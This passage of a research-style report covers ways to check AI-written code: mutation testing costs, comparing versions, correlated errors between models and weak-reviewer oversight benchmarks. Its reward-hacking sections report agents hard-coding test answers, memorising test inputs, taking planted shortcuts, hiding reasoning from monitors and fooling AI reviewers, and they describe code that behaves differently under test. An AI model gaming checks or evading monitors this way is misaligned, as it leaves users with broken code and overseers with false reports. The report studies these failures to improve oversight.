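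- Test a random sample. Trying 400 of the 20,000 mutants takes about 13 hours and estimates the share killed to within five percentage points or so. But the sample has only a 2% chance of including any particular mutant, such as the one that changes `>=` to `>` in `price`.
- Try crude mutants first. In Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era*, the security company describes a tool that first replaces a statement with an error or deletes it. If the tests still pass, the tool skips subtler mutants on that line, because the line clearly needs a better test.

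Savings of this kind multiply. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies mutation testing to AI agents, using 30% of the mutation operators and half the usual number of trials reduces the cost to 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the original.

Google had combined several of these methods by 2021. Its service mutated only changed lines that at least one test ran, and made at most one mutant per line. It also skipped code where developers rarely found mutants useful, such as logging and timeouts. On a sample of 5,000 changes, the usual method produced a median of 820 mutants per change. Limiting mutants to one per line reduced this to 77, and also skipping code where mutants were rarely useful reduced it to 7. At two minutes per mutant, the total time falls from 27 hours to 14 minutes.

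It also saved people's time. Petrović and colleagues say that dealing with one surviving mutant takes several minutes. If an eighth of the 820 mutants survived, a developer would have about 100 to examine, which could take all day. Google showed surviving mutants to the author and reviewers during code review. The share that developers considered useful rose from about 15% to 89% as engineers added rules for what to skip. That share counts only mutants that received feedback, about 3% of those shown.

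These shortcuts can hide a gap like the one in `price`. If Google's method happened to change `and` to `or` in the condition, the three tests would kill that mutant, the service would make no others on the line, and nobody would learn that the tests don't check the discount threshold. Trail of Bits' method would do better here because the tests would catch the crude mutants, so the tool would go on to generate the `>` mutant.

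### The cost of mutants written by models

A language model takes longer than a set of rules to make one mutant, but it may waste fewer attempts. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave models a short program and its tests and asked for a bug the tests would miss. They counted a mutant as useful if it passed the original tests but failed a much larger hidden suite.

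On one set of exercises, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini took 29.7 seconds per mutant, while mutmut, a rule-based tool, took 2.4. But 81% of the model's mutants were useful, compared with 4% of mutmut's, so the model took less time per useful mutant (36.6 seconds, compared with 54.0 for mutmut). The exercises had fewer than eight original tests on average, so the model could read them all with little compute. That would be harder in a repository with thousands of tests.

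The result also depends on which rule-based tool the models are compared with. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation* (2026) found that models made mutants up to 13 times faster than an existing tool for Simulink, a system for designing software as diagrams.

Model fees were already low in an earlier experiment, *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2025), where generating roughly 6,700 mutants for 13 JavaScript packages cost about $3.62. Generating the mutants took 6.6 hours, and running the tests took another 7.1.

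### The bill for 1,000 edits

The table below scales up measured costs from several studies. Hu and colleagues measured DiffTestGen and reran Testora with GPT-5 mini, while Pradel measured Testora with the older GPT-4o mini. The figures for property-based testing come from Maaz and colleagues, and those for proofs from the C-to-Rust study by Kim and colleagues.

| Check | Model fees each | Running time each | Fees for 1,000 | Hours for 1,000 |
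|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffTestGen, per pull request | $0.041 | 15.9 min | $41 | 264 |
| Testora in its own paper, per pull request | $0.003 | 12.3 min | $3 | 205 |
| Testora rerun, per pull request | $0.018 | 8.9 min | $18 | 149 |
| Agent writing property-based tests, per module | $5.87 | 8.8 min | $5,870 | 147 |
| AI-written equivalence proof, per short program | $2.91 | 23 min | $2,910 | 383 |

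The two Testora rows aren't a direct comparison of models. The rerun used about a quarter as many input tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) as the original run, so it probably left out the step for checking whether a difference was intended.

Testora takes 12.3 minutes, about 40% of the time that an average paying project on GitHub spends on automatic checks for a new pull request. It spends most of that time building the project and running tests. Pradel suggests saving time by reusing stored builds and running the tests in parallel.

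This comparison of fees with other costs assumes that a machine costs $0.50 an hour and a reviewer costs $60 an hour. At that rate, DiffTestGen's 264 hours of machine time cost $132, over three times its model fees. Machine time costs more than the model fees whenever a machine costs more than about 16 cents an hour.

Reviewers' time would cost even more. DiffTestGen found a difference in 80% of pull requests, so 1,000 edits would produce about 800 questions for reviewers. At three minutes each, answering them would take 40 hours and cost $2,400. In a sample of 70 pull requests, Testora's classifier flagged one in ten. If it did the same here, reviewers would get 80 questions, which would take four hours and cost $240. The total would then be about $413, or 41 cents per edit, with only a tenth going to DiffTestGen's fees. The classifier would add a little to the fees and would miss some real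 regressions.

Model fees are much higher for agents that use large models over many steps. Testing 1,000 modules with the property-writing agent would cost $5,870 in model fees and about $73 in machine time. The agent would also write about 1,050 bug reports. If each took a person ten minutes to review, the reviews would take 176 hours and cost more than $10,000.

### Minutes per question

The human time per confirmed bug is the number of questions per bug multiplied by the minutes per question. Meta's catching tests required about five questions per bug, including the one that revealed it. At three minutes per question, that is about 15 minutes per bug.

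The time it takes to check each alarm can matter more than how often the alarms are right. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent from a tool that looks for bugs without running the code. Of 433 alarms, 105 were real bugs, or about one in four. Each alarm took 10 to 20 minutes to inspect, so reviewers spent 41 to 82 minutes per bug. Tencent's alarms were right slightly more often than Meta's, yet each confirmed bug took several times as long. Tencent's reviewers had to work out whether the program could ever reach the reported error, which takes longer than answering Meta's question of whether somebody expected a particular change.

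Models can take over some of this work. In the Tencent study, they judged each alarm in 2 to 110 seconds for at most $0.12. The best method removed 94–98% of the false alarms. If it removed 94% and kept every real bug, the human time would fall to 12–24 minutes per bug. More thorough filters can take longer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes one that combines a model with a program analyser to check warnings about Linux drivers. It took about ten minutes of machine time per case.

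This measure leaves out missed bugs, so a filter that discards real bugs along with false alarms can appear cheap.

### Code that stays out of reach

These costs apply only to code that can be built and run repeatedly. Pradel left out projects that wouldn't build reliably in a container, an isolated environment with fixed software versions. Tip and colleagues considered a collection of old JavaScript bugs but found most of the projects unusable because they needed outdated libraries and had tests that passed or failed unpredictably.

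Large edits are also a problem. Testora skipped 749 of 1,274 merged pull requests. Some changed only tests or documentation, but others changed more than three main source files, which Pradel considered too complex for the tool. DiffTestGen has the same three-file limit. Agents can easily exceed it, so a team may have to ask them for smaller edits before it can use these tools.

Some kinds of software are hard to check even when they build:

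- **Graphical interfaces.** A test can call `price` directly, but checking a checkout page means clicking through it and deciding which visual changes matter. Pradel leaves such programs to future work. The functions behind the page are easier to test, though they won't reveal that a button has disappeared.
- **Distributed systems.** Results can depend on the order in which messages arrive. Ten independent messages can arrive in over 3.6 million orders, and a few repeated runs will try almost none of them.
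- **Hardware.** Code that controls a motor may need the actual motor, and a faulty mutant could damage it. A simulator is safer but may leave out the behaviour that matters.
- **Model training.** If one training run takes a day, testing 50 mutants takes 50 machine-days. Random variation can also hide a small loss of quality. Engineers can compare individual pieces, such as the data loader or a single training step with fixed random numbers, but some mistakes only show up after a long run.

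### Choosing checks for an edit

An expensive check makes sense when a mistake would be expensive too. Let *p* be the chance that an edit contains a harmful change, *d* the chance that the check finds it, *H* the cost of missing it and *C* the cost of the check. The check is worth running if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*.

If *p* is 1% and *d* is 50%, the 41-cent comparison is worthwhile when a missed mistake would cost more than about $83. A $2.91 proof is worthwhile when the mistake would cost more than $582, before counting anybody's time. These probabilities are guesses, but they show why a team might compare versions routinely and save proofs for payments or security. Becker and colleagues made a similar choice at Meta, where they reserved catching tests for high-risk edits and ran the work overnight on spare machines.

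For any edit, the first step is to build the code and run the existing tests. The next steps depend on the request.

A refactoring is best checked by comparing the old and new versions, starting with inputs from the existing tests and then adding values around any changed condition, such as a total of 100 in `price`. If the function is important and self-contained, a solver or proof can then cover the untested inputs. Mutation testing should come before the refactoring.

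To check a bug fix, a reviewer can start with the reported failure. If customers complain that members who spend 100 get no discount, the test `price(100, True) == 90` should fail on the old version and pass on the new one. The reviewer can then compare the versions on inputs that the report doesn't mention, because the fix shouldn't change those results. If the report implies a general rule, such as "every member who spends at least 100 gets a discount", a property-based test can look for other cases that the fix missed.

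A good first check for a new feature is a set of tests taken from the request, such as `price(500, True) == 400` for the 20% discount. Comparing the old and new code on totals below 500 can then reveal unwanted changes. After that, mutating the changed lines shows whether the new tests would fail if the threshold moved to 501. If the feature handles money or access to private data, it may also be worth running a wider search with property-based tests, or proving that nothing outside the request has changed.

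## Whether the checks are independent of the AI being checked

A team that runs several checks on an edit gains little if they all tend to miss the same mistakes. This is a particular risk when one model writes the code, the tests and the description. A check is *independent* of the author to the extent that the author's mistake doesn't make the check's mistake more likely. Full independence means

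P(check is wrong | author is wrong) = P(check is wrong).

Suppose the agent wrongly believes that the discount starts above 100. If it also writes the test, it will probably give 100 as the expected result of `price(100, True)`. A shop assistant who writes down the expected price from memory could also get it wrong, but the agent's mistake doesn't make the assistant's error more likely.

The same idea applies to two checks. Suppose each misses 20% of faults.

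| Relation between the checks | Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Faults that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
| Partly correlated | 50% | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% |
| Fully correlated | 100% | 0.2 × 1 = 20% |

A third independent check would reduce the 4% to 0.8%. A third fully correlated check would leave the 20% unchanged.

The code and the check can reflect a *shared misunderstanding*, such as the belief that the discount starts above 100. They can also have a *shared blind spot*, if both were written without considering a total of exactly 100. An author that can see the check may *optimise to pass* it, changing the code until the check passes, whether or not the code is right.

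### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams each write their own version of a program. In *N-version programming*, a computer runs several versions and takes the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by accepting any output on which two versions agreed, instead of working out the right answers.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption behind these ideas. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the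 outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers used each program's failure rate to calculate how often independent programs would fail together:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails).

About 127 joint failures would be expected in a million tests, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, almost ten times as many.

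Some of the shared mistakes came from incomplete reasoning about geometry. A program can tell whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. An angle of either zero or 180 degrees means a straight line, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the shared faults. They tested only one small problem, and they concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted but did not rule out using it.

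*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently.

Using a different agent tool helped only a little. Of the pairs of faulty programs from the same tool, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different tools. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

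Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. About 68% of the possible trios never failed, but the others averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. This suggests that voting removed most of the mistakes that programs made individually, but not the shared circle mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

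### Correlated errors between language models

Language models also make similar mistakes to each other outside programming. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

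In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of older models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they came from the same company or were more accurate. A stronger reviewer may therefore catch more mistakes overall, but the ones it misses may be more like those a strong code-writing model makes.

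These figures don't apply directly to code. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so models sometimes pick the same one by chance, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) reports how often tests written by a model detect faults in that model's own code. Five smaller models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote solutions to programming exercises. The researchers kept faulty solutions, favouring those whose faults were hard to expose, and asked the same model to write tests. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when written in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

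The better tests were probably better because their expected values were more accurate, since they often triggered fewer faults and did not consistently outnumber the other tests or cover more code. Asking a model to reason step by step or check its own tests did not make up for showing it the faulty code. Even a deliberately vague task description worked better alone than the full description with the code.

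Hiding the code is therefore an easy improvement, but the tests still missed three-quarters of these faults. A model that misreads a task once may misread it again in a fresh conversation. The study didn't test whether using a different model would help, but Ron and colleagues' results suggest it would somewhat.

A reviewer can combine these precautions by having a different company's model write tests from the original request without seeing the new code. If the tests pass, both models may still have made the same mistake. A failing test is more informative because it shows that at least one model is wrong.

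### What each check takes from the author

This table orders the techniques from least to most reliant on the author's beliefs, assuming that the author didn't choose the inputs or the statement to prove.

| Check | What it takes from the author of the edit |
|---|---|
| Comparing the new version with the old one | Only the new code |
| A solver's proof that the two versions agree | Only the new code |
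| Tests that another model writes from the original request | Nothing directly, but both models may misread the request |
| Checks based on the agent's description | The agent's account of what should change |
| Properties or expected values that the agent writes | The agent's beliefs about the right answers |

It is harder to say whether mutation testing is independent, because it evaluates tests. Rule-based mutants don't depend on the author's beliefs, but the tests they evaluate may contain expected values that the author copied from faulty code.

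A check can lose its independence from the agent. If the agent chooses the inputs for a comparison, it may leave out the case it forgot in the code. If the agent also wrote the old version, the two versions may agree only because it repeated an earlier mistake. When a comparison does find a difference, a model that shares the agent's misunderstanding may judge the difference to be intended.

### Working around visible tests

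*Reward hacking* is when an AI system gets a high score in a way that the designer of the score didn't intend. An agent could pass all three original tests of `price` with a function that returns 135 when a member spends 150 and the full total in every other case. Members who spend 100 or more would then lose the discount unless they spend exactly 150.

This can happen in everyday use, when someone tells an agent to keep working until the tests pass, and in training, when developers reward a model for passing tests. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, so a model that passes by writing a special case for 150 becomes more likely to write special cases.

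*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pass rates on visible and hidden tests across 30 large tasks, such as building a database. Agents could see tests of individual features but not tests that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many hidden ones. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. One agent, asked to build a compiler, instead produced a 2,900-line program that had memorised the test inputs.

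More capable models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code didn't reliably close the gap. The researchers treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, but it also includes honest mistakes, such as when an agent tries to build a working database but fails to make two features work together.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tried to separate the two in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that gave agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the test files. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of its solutions, Claude Code in 2.1% and Gemini CLI in none. On the other nine, whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, the rates were 44%, 33% and 22% respectively. The benchmark first appeared in November 2025, and these three agents used models that are now old.

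The researchers compared three ways of detecting such behaviour. They held back some of the tests, looked for changes to the test files, and asked language models to judge the code.

| Method | What it found | Misses and false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Flagged 14 solutions, 10 of which hard-coded answers or used an unsound shortcut | The other four were honest mistakes, and three unsound shortcuts by Claude Code passed every test |
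| Test-file check | One edit and several deletions, all by Gemini CLI | The submitted solutions were correct anyway, and hard-coding leaves the files unchanged |
| GPT-5 as a judge | 10 of the 12 cases that people had confirmed | Three false alarms among 308 solutions |

The held-out tests missed the shortcuts because they came from the same collection as the visible tests, so a shortcut that worked on the visible tests could also work on the held-out ones. The judge did best, but people mostly reviewed solutions that an automatic method had flagged, so there could be cases that all the methods missed.

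Judges do worse on more realistic work. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 longer coding sessions, about half of which contained a planted reward hack. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, GPT-5.2, the best judge, scored 0.45 when it read each session separately and 0.63 when it could compare several. Judges had the most trouble with hacks they could recognise only by understanding the code's purpose.

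### Rates for newer models

More recent models still work around checks, at rates that depend heavily on the task. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave 12 models text games with planted ways to cheat, such as a hidden file containing the answer. The average cheating rate was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models generally cheated more on harder games. Forbidding cheating reduced the rate but didn't eliminate it.

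*BAITBENCH* (2026), which also planted shortcuts in its machine-learning tasks, reports much higher rates. GPT-5.4 took the shortcuts in 51% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 71%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which Claude Opus 4.6 attempted reward hacking in about 80% of runs on an early set of tasks.

METR also found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

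Everyday rates are probably lower, because many of these tasks were designed to tempt the model. Rogero cites the research group Transluce, which analysed real coding sessions and judged that nearly 2% contained severe misbehaviour. That figure covers sessions in which agents overstated their success or weakened a review process.

### Fresh inputs and mutants

Generating inputs after the agent submits its code makes memorising answers much less useful. The version of `price` that handles only the visible tests gives the wrong price for almost half of all inputs with totals up to 10,000, because nearly every member loses the discount. A test with ten fresh random inputs, using the old version's outputs as the correct answers, would miss the problem only about 0.1% of the time.

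Fresh inputs defend well against memorised answers, but catching narrow mistakes, such as a change from `>=` to `>`, still requires inputs near the boundaries.

Creating the mutants after submission protects tests in a similar way. An agent that knew the mutants in advance could write tests that kill only those, but new mutants would show whether the tests check the program's behaviour more broadly.

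Repeated submissions weaken even fresh checks. Suppose each faulty edit has a 20% chance of passing. If an agent submits five different faulty edits and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A reviewer should therefore know how many attempts failed before one passed.

Fresh random inputs also give little assurance against behaviour an author has deliberately concealed. By the sampling formula given earlier, if two versions differ on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have a 99.9% chance of missing the difference. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing can't establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that experiments can't justify assuming that versions fail independently at those rates. A proof that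 covers every input would be stronger evidence if it also covers all the effects that matter.

### Using the checks as a training reward

Developers could also reward a model during training for passing these checks. A model rewarded for preserving a program's behaviour on new inputs, including values near boundaries, would probably learn to make fewer mistakes like the one in `price`.

But each reward would also favour unwanted behaviour. A model could match the old version by leaving the code unchanged, so a refactoring reward would also have to measure whether the code improved. For a new feature, rewarding agreement with the old version would discourage the requested change. Rewarding a high mutation score could teach a model to copy its program's outputs into tests as the expected results, since such tests kill many mutants even when the outputs are wrong.

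Fresh inputs wouldn't prevent a model from learning what kinds of inputs the generator produces. If the generator never produced totals above 10,000, the model wouldn't be penalized for mistakes on such totals.

Research on other training signals gives reason for caution. Rogero describes research in which developers based part of a model's reward on a monitor that read its written reasoning. Models could then learn to disguise that reasoning while continuing to game their tasks. In research by Anthropic, a model that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable reduced these other behaviours, although later work found gaps in the method.

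Developers can keep some checks out of training and build them with a different input generator and expected values written by people. If a model's scores rise on the checks used in training but not on the reserved ones, the model is probably getting better at passing those checks without writing better code.

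## The case for these tools as scalable oversight

The case for using these techniques to let people or weaker models supervise stronger coding agents depends on five premises:

1. The faults that matter show up when the code runs.
2. Checking an edit costs less than writing it.
3. The check doesn't depend on the author's honesty or skill.
4. A weaker supervisor can use the result.
5. All of this remains true as agents improve.

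If a premise fails for some edit, the supervisor has to read the code or trust the agent.

### Faults that show up when code runs

The best support for these tools comes from records of what goes wrong in AI-written code. Susnjak and Soltanian Fard Jahromi (2025), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, found that studies most often report functional bugs (roughly, wrong results) and stability bugs (roughly, crashes). In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, the most common worry. But 12 were concerned about losing their own understanding of the code and 10 about security holes, and comparing outputs does little to help with either.

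A badly designed change can leave every output the same. Suppose an agent copies the shop's discount rule into a second function instead of calling `price`. The prices stay the same, but the next person to change the threshold may update only one copy. People write badly designed code too. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), tools that inspect code without running it flagged 55% of the human-written Python samples. Nearly half of the warnings were about code that used parts of a program meant to be private.

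Security holes can be just as hard to see from outputs. A checkout page that pastes a customer's name into a database command works for ordinary names. A comparison would expose the hole only if a test used a malicious name and the old version handled it safely. A password written into the code might never affect an output. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) therefore looked for vulnerabilities with Semgrep, a tool that searches code for risky patterns.

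The strongest objection is that a program can run correctly but serve the wrong goal. Sun and colleagues asked Codex to choose the best settings for a classifier. Codex delivered a candidate that got 90 of 120 validation examples right, compared with 86 for the baseline. But eight of the candidate's 80 extra training examples were altered copies of validation records, so the higher score was poor evidence that it would do better on new data. Running the program again would have produced the same misleading score. In a second run, a review tool prompted Codex to check where the training data came from, and Codex found the problem and kept the baseline.

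### The cost of checking

Comparing two versions can be cheap, as the earlier estimate of 41 cents per edit shows. The main objection is that checking a change takes little effort only if someone already knows what the program should do. This is easy to know for a refactoring, but a person could take longer to specify a large new feature in detail than an agent takes to write it.

Agents also increase the number of edits. If a team merges eight times as many edits and each takes as long to check as before, the team must spend eight times as long checking. People may respond by checking less. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on an AI more when its output takes more effort to check.

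### Independence from the author

Comparing old and new outputs requires nothing from the agent except its code, so a persuasive summary can't change the result of `price(100, True)`.

But it can change how a supervisor interprets the result. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading pull request descriptions persuaded AI reviewers to approve changes that undid security fixes. Code can also behave differently during a test. If an edit charges the wrong price only when a setting shows that the program is running in the real shop, a comparison on a test server will find no difference. The premise therefore holds better for honest mistakes than for deliberate deception.

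### Weaker models reading test results

Guo and colleagues tested whether weaker models can use the results of a check. They collected 411 *traces*, which are records of an agent's steps, logs, final summary and patch. The main set has 154 traces from GPT-5.4 working on issues in ten Python projects. According to the benchmark's official tests, 101 of the patches were defective. Most of these (76) left out required behaviour, which a comparison of versions can't reveal. Another 9 caused regressions, and 16 contained no change.

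One omission involved a type of database query in Django, a web framework, that was supposed to reject any value other than true or false. The agent added a check that the value was in `(True, False)`, along with a test. But Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the check still accepted the number 1.

The six reviewers were older or smaller models than GPT-5.4. Each could accept a patch, reject it or answer "uncertain", and the majority of five votes decided. When the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was given only the patches, it accepted all nine omissions in a preliminary set.

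The researchers then gave the reviewers organised notes that matched the changed code to the requirements and listed possible problems that nobody had verified. In another condition, the reviewers also learned whether the patch had passed the official tests. The table shows the results for 122 traces that the researchers had held back while designing the experiment.

| Reviewer | Defects caught with notes | Good patches rejected with notes | Defects caught with test results | Good patches rejected with test results |
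|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

When given the test results, five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches. GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. Larger models did not consistently do better.

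The official tests also defined which patches were good, so these numbers are less impressive than they look. A short script that rejected every patch with a failing test would have scored 100% too. The experiment shows that most of these models can follow a clear verdict.

Llama sometimes misread even clear test results. It rejected a correct patch to a PHP project, claiming the tests had failed while quoting a line that showed they had passed. It made this kind of mistake on 10 of 61 correct patches in a separate set. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend that software act on a decisive test result without asking a small model to interpret it.

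In another experiment, the researchers deleted a piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches. With organised notes alone, Llama caught 7% of these omissions and GPT-4.1 caught 53%. Both caught all of them when the notes identified the missing logic. So weak reviewers can use an accurate warning but need something else to produce it.

### Producing the checks automatically

A real supervisor doesn't have the official tests, so Guo and colleagues also built a system that makes its own checks:

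1. It rejects the patch if it contains no changes.
2. It rejects the patch if a tool finds an error, such as an undefined name, that the patch caused.
3. A language model reads the issue and the patch and writes a test. The system keeps the test only if it fails on the old code because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the patched code, accepting the patch if the test passes and rejecting it if the test fails.
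4. If no check has settled the matter, Llama 3.1 8B makes the decision or answers "uncertain".

On 121 of the held-back traces, the system caught 76% of the defective patches but rejected 66% of the good ones. On 59 traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 80% and 67%. The published rates for the 121 traces imply these counts:

| Decision | Defective patches | Good patches |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 68 | 21 |
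| Accepted | 15 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 6 | 7 |

The system's verdicts were close to useless on this sample. Of the patches it rejected, 76% were defective, compared with 74% of all patches. It accepted 19 patches, 15 of which were defective. Someone who rejected every patch without looking would have been right more often than the system was when it made a decision.

The automatic checks settled only 36 cases. Llama handled the other 85 in the last step and caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. When a generated test still failed on the patched code, rejecting the patch was right 82% of the time. Accepting a patch because the test passed was right only 30% of the time, since a patch can satisfy one test and still omit something else. A supervisor could reasonably send a patch back because of a failed test, but shouldn't approve it just because one test passed.

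The model that wrote the tests had seen the agent's patch, so it could have copied the agent's mistakes. But in a preliminary set of 32 traces, none of its tests passed on the agent's patch and failed on the correct one. Tests written without seeing the patch did worse. Requiring every test to fail on the old code may have helped.

Restricting how agents write code could also make weak reviewers more effective. In *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026), a small model found 10 of 11 planted backdoors, up from 6, when the code followed strict conventions and the model had a tool for looking up documentation.

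### Reviewers that can run code

Stronger reviewers make a different kind of mistake. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches to Django. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests. The reviewers could read the project, run commands and write their own tests. They worked at low, medium and high effort, and the table shows the high-effort results.

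| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | $0.008 |

The models rejected few correct patches but accepted about half of the wrong ones. Haiku, the smallest, did almost as well as Opus at about a fifteenth of the cost, although the sample is too small to show that they are equally good. At low effort, Opus ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews, even though it could run code.

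In many of the mistakes, the models detected the defect but misjudged it. Across all effort levels, they accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they had described the defect that made the patch wrong. They may sometimes have been right to accept these patches. A language model later judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue didn't require the behaviour that the stricter test checked. It found a clear requirement for only six patches, and Opus at high effort accepted one of those.

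So these reviewers could often run the program but had no oracle to tell them whether its behavior was correct. Someone who knew what the users needed could have settled many of these cases by reading the model's description of the defect.

### Finding silent changes by reading

SilentSwap tests whether models can find silent changes by reading alone. It is one of three parts of AgentMonBench, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, and covers 100 projects with five planted changes each. A model receives the project's documentation and the altered code, but not the old version. It can search and read files but can't run them. It must report five changes and, for each, give the location, the old and new behaviour, and an input or situation that would reveal the difference.

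The benchmark uses three scores, each from 0 to 1:

- **Localization score** measures how closely the lines that the model names match the altered lines. The model gets no credit for a change unless it names the right file and the right function or other unit of code.
- **Localization correctness** depends on how many locations two AI judges consider right. A project scores 1 for all five, 0.5 for three or four, and 0 for fewer.
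- **Change correctness** depends on how many changes the model describes accurately. A project scores 1 for all five, 0.5 for four, and 0 for three or fewer.

A model that correctly described three changes in every project, or 60% of all changes, would therefore score 0 for change correctness.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the score with ordinary access to the code. The second is the score with a tool that groups related code and shows it beside the matching documentation.

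| Model | Localization score | Localization correctness | Change correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.43 → 0.57 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.54 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.27 |
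| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.26 → 0.49 | 0.17 → 0.32 | 0.13 → 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.23 | 0.14 → 0.16 |

The best models could explain most of the changes, which is impressive given that they had no old version for comparison. The setup helped them by revealing that there were exactly five changes, but running them with reasoning off or set to low held them back.

Real supervisors don't know whether there is anything to find. In a separate test, models had to decide whether a project contained a change that the user should know about. Without the tool, Kimi K3 raised an alarm for 86% of projects with such a change and 38% of projects without one. With the tool, the figures were 88% and 22%.

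Reading code and running it have complementary strengths. Rerunning the existing tests would find none of the 500 changes, while a model that reads the code can find many of them and identify the rule each one breaks. Running the code can confirm that a suspected change is real, and running both versions on the right inputs would expose all 500. Since the models already have to suggest revealing inputs, a tool could run those on both versions and discard any suspected change whose inputs produced no difference, though Sun and colleagues didn't test this combination.

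FeedbackTrace, another part of AgentMonBench, uses 100 real coding sessions in which a user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The model sees the session up to that point and has to identify the decision. The best models cited the right evidence in 61% of sessions. In one session, the agent's cleanup step would have deleted data that the user wanted to keep. Running the cleanup code would show that it deletes the data, but only the user could say whether that was acceptable.

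### What people can judge

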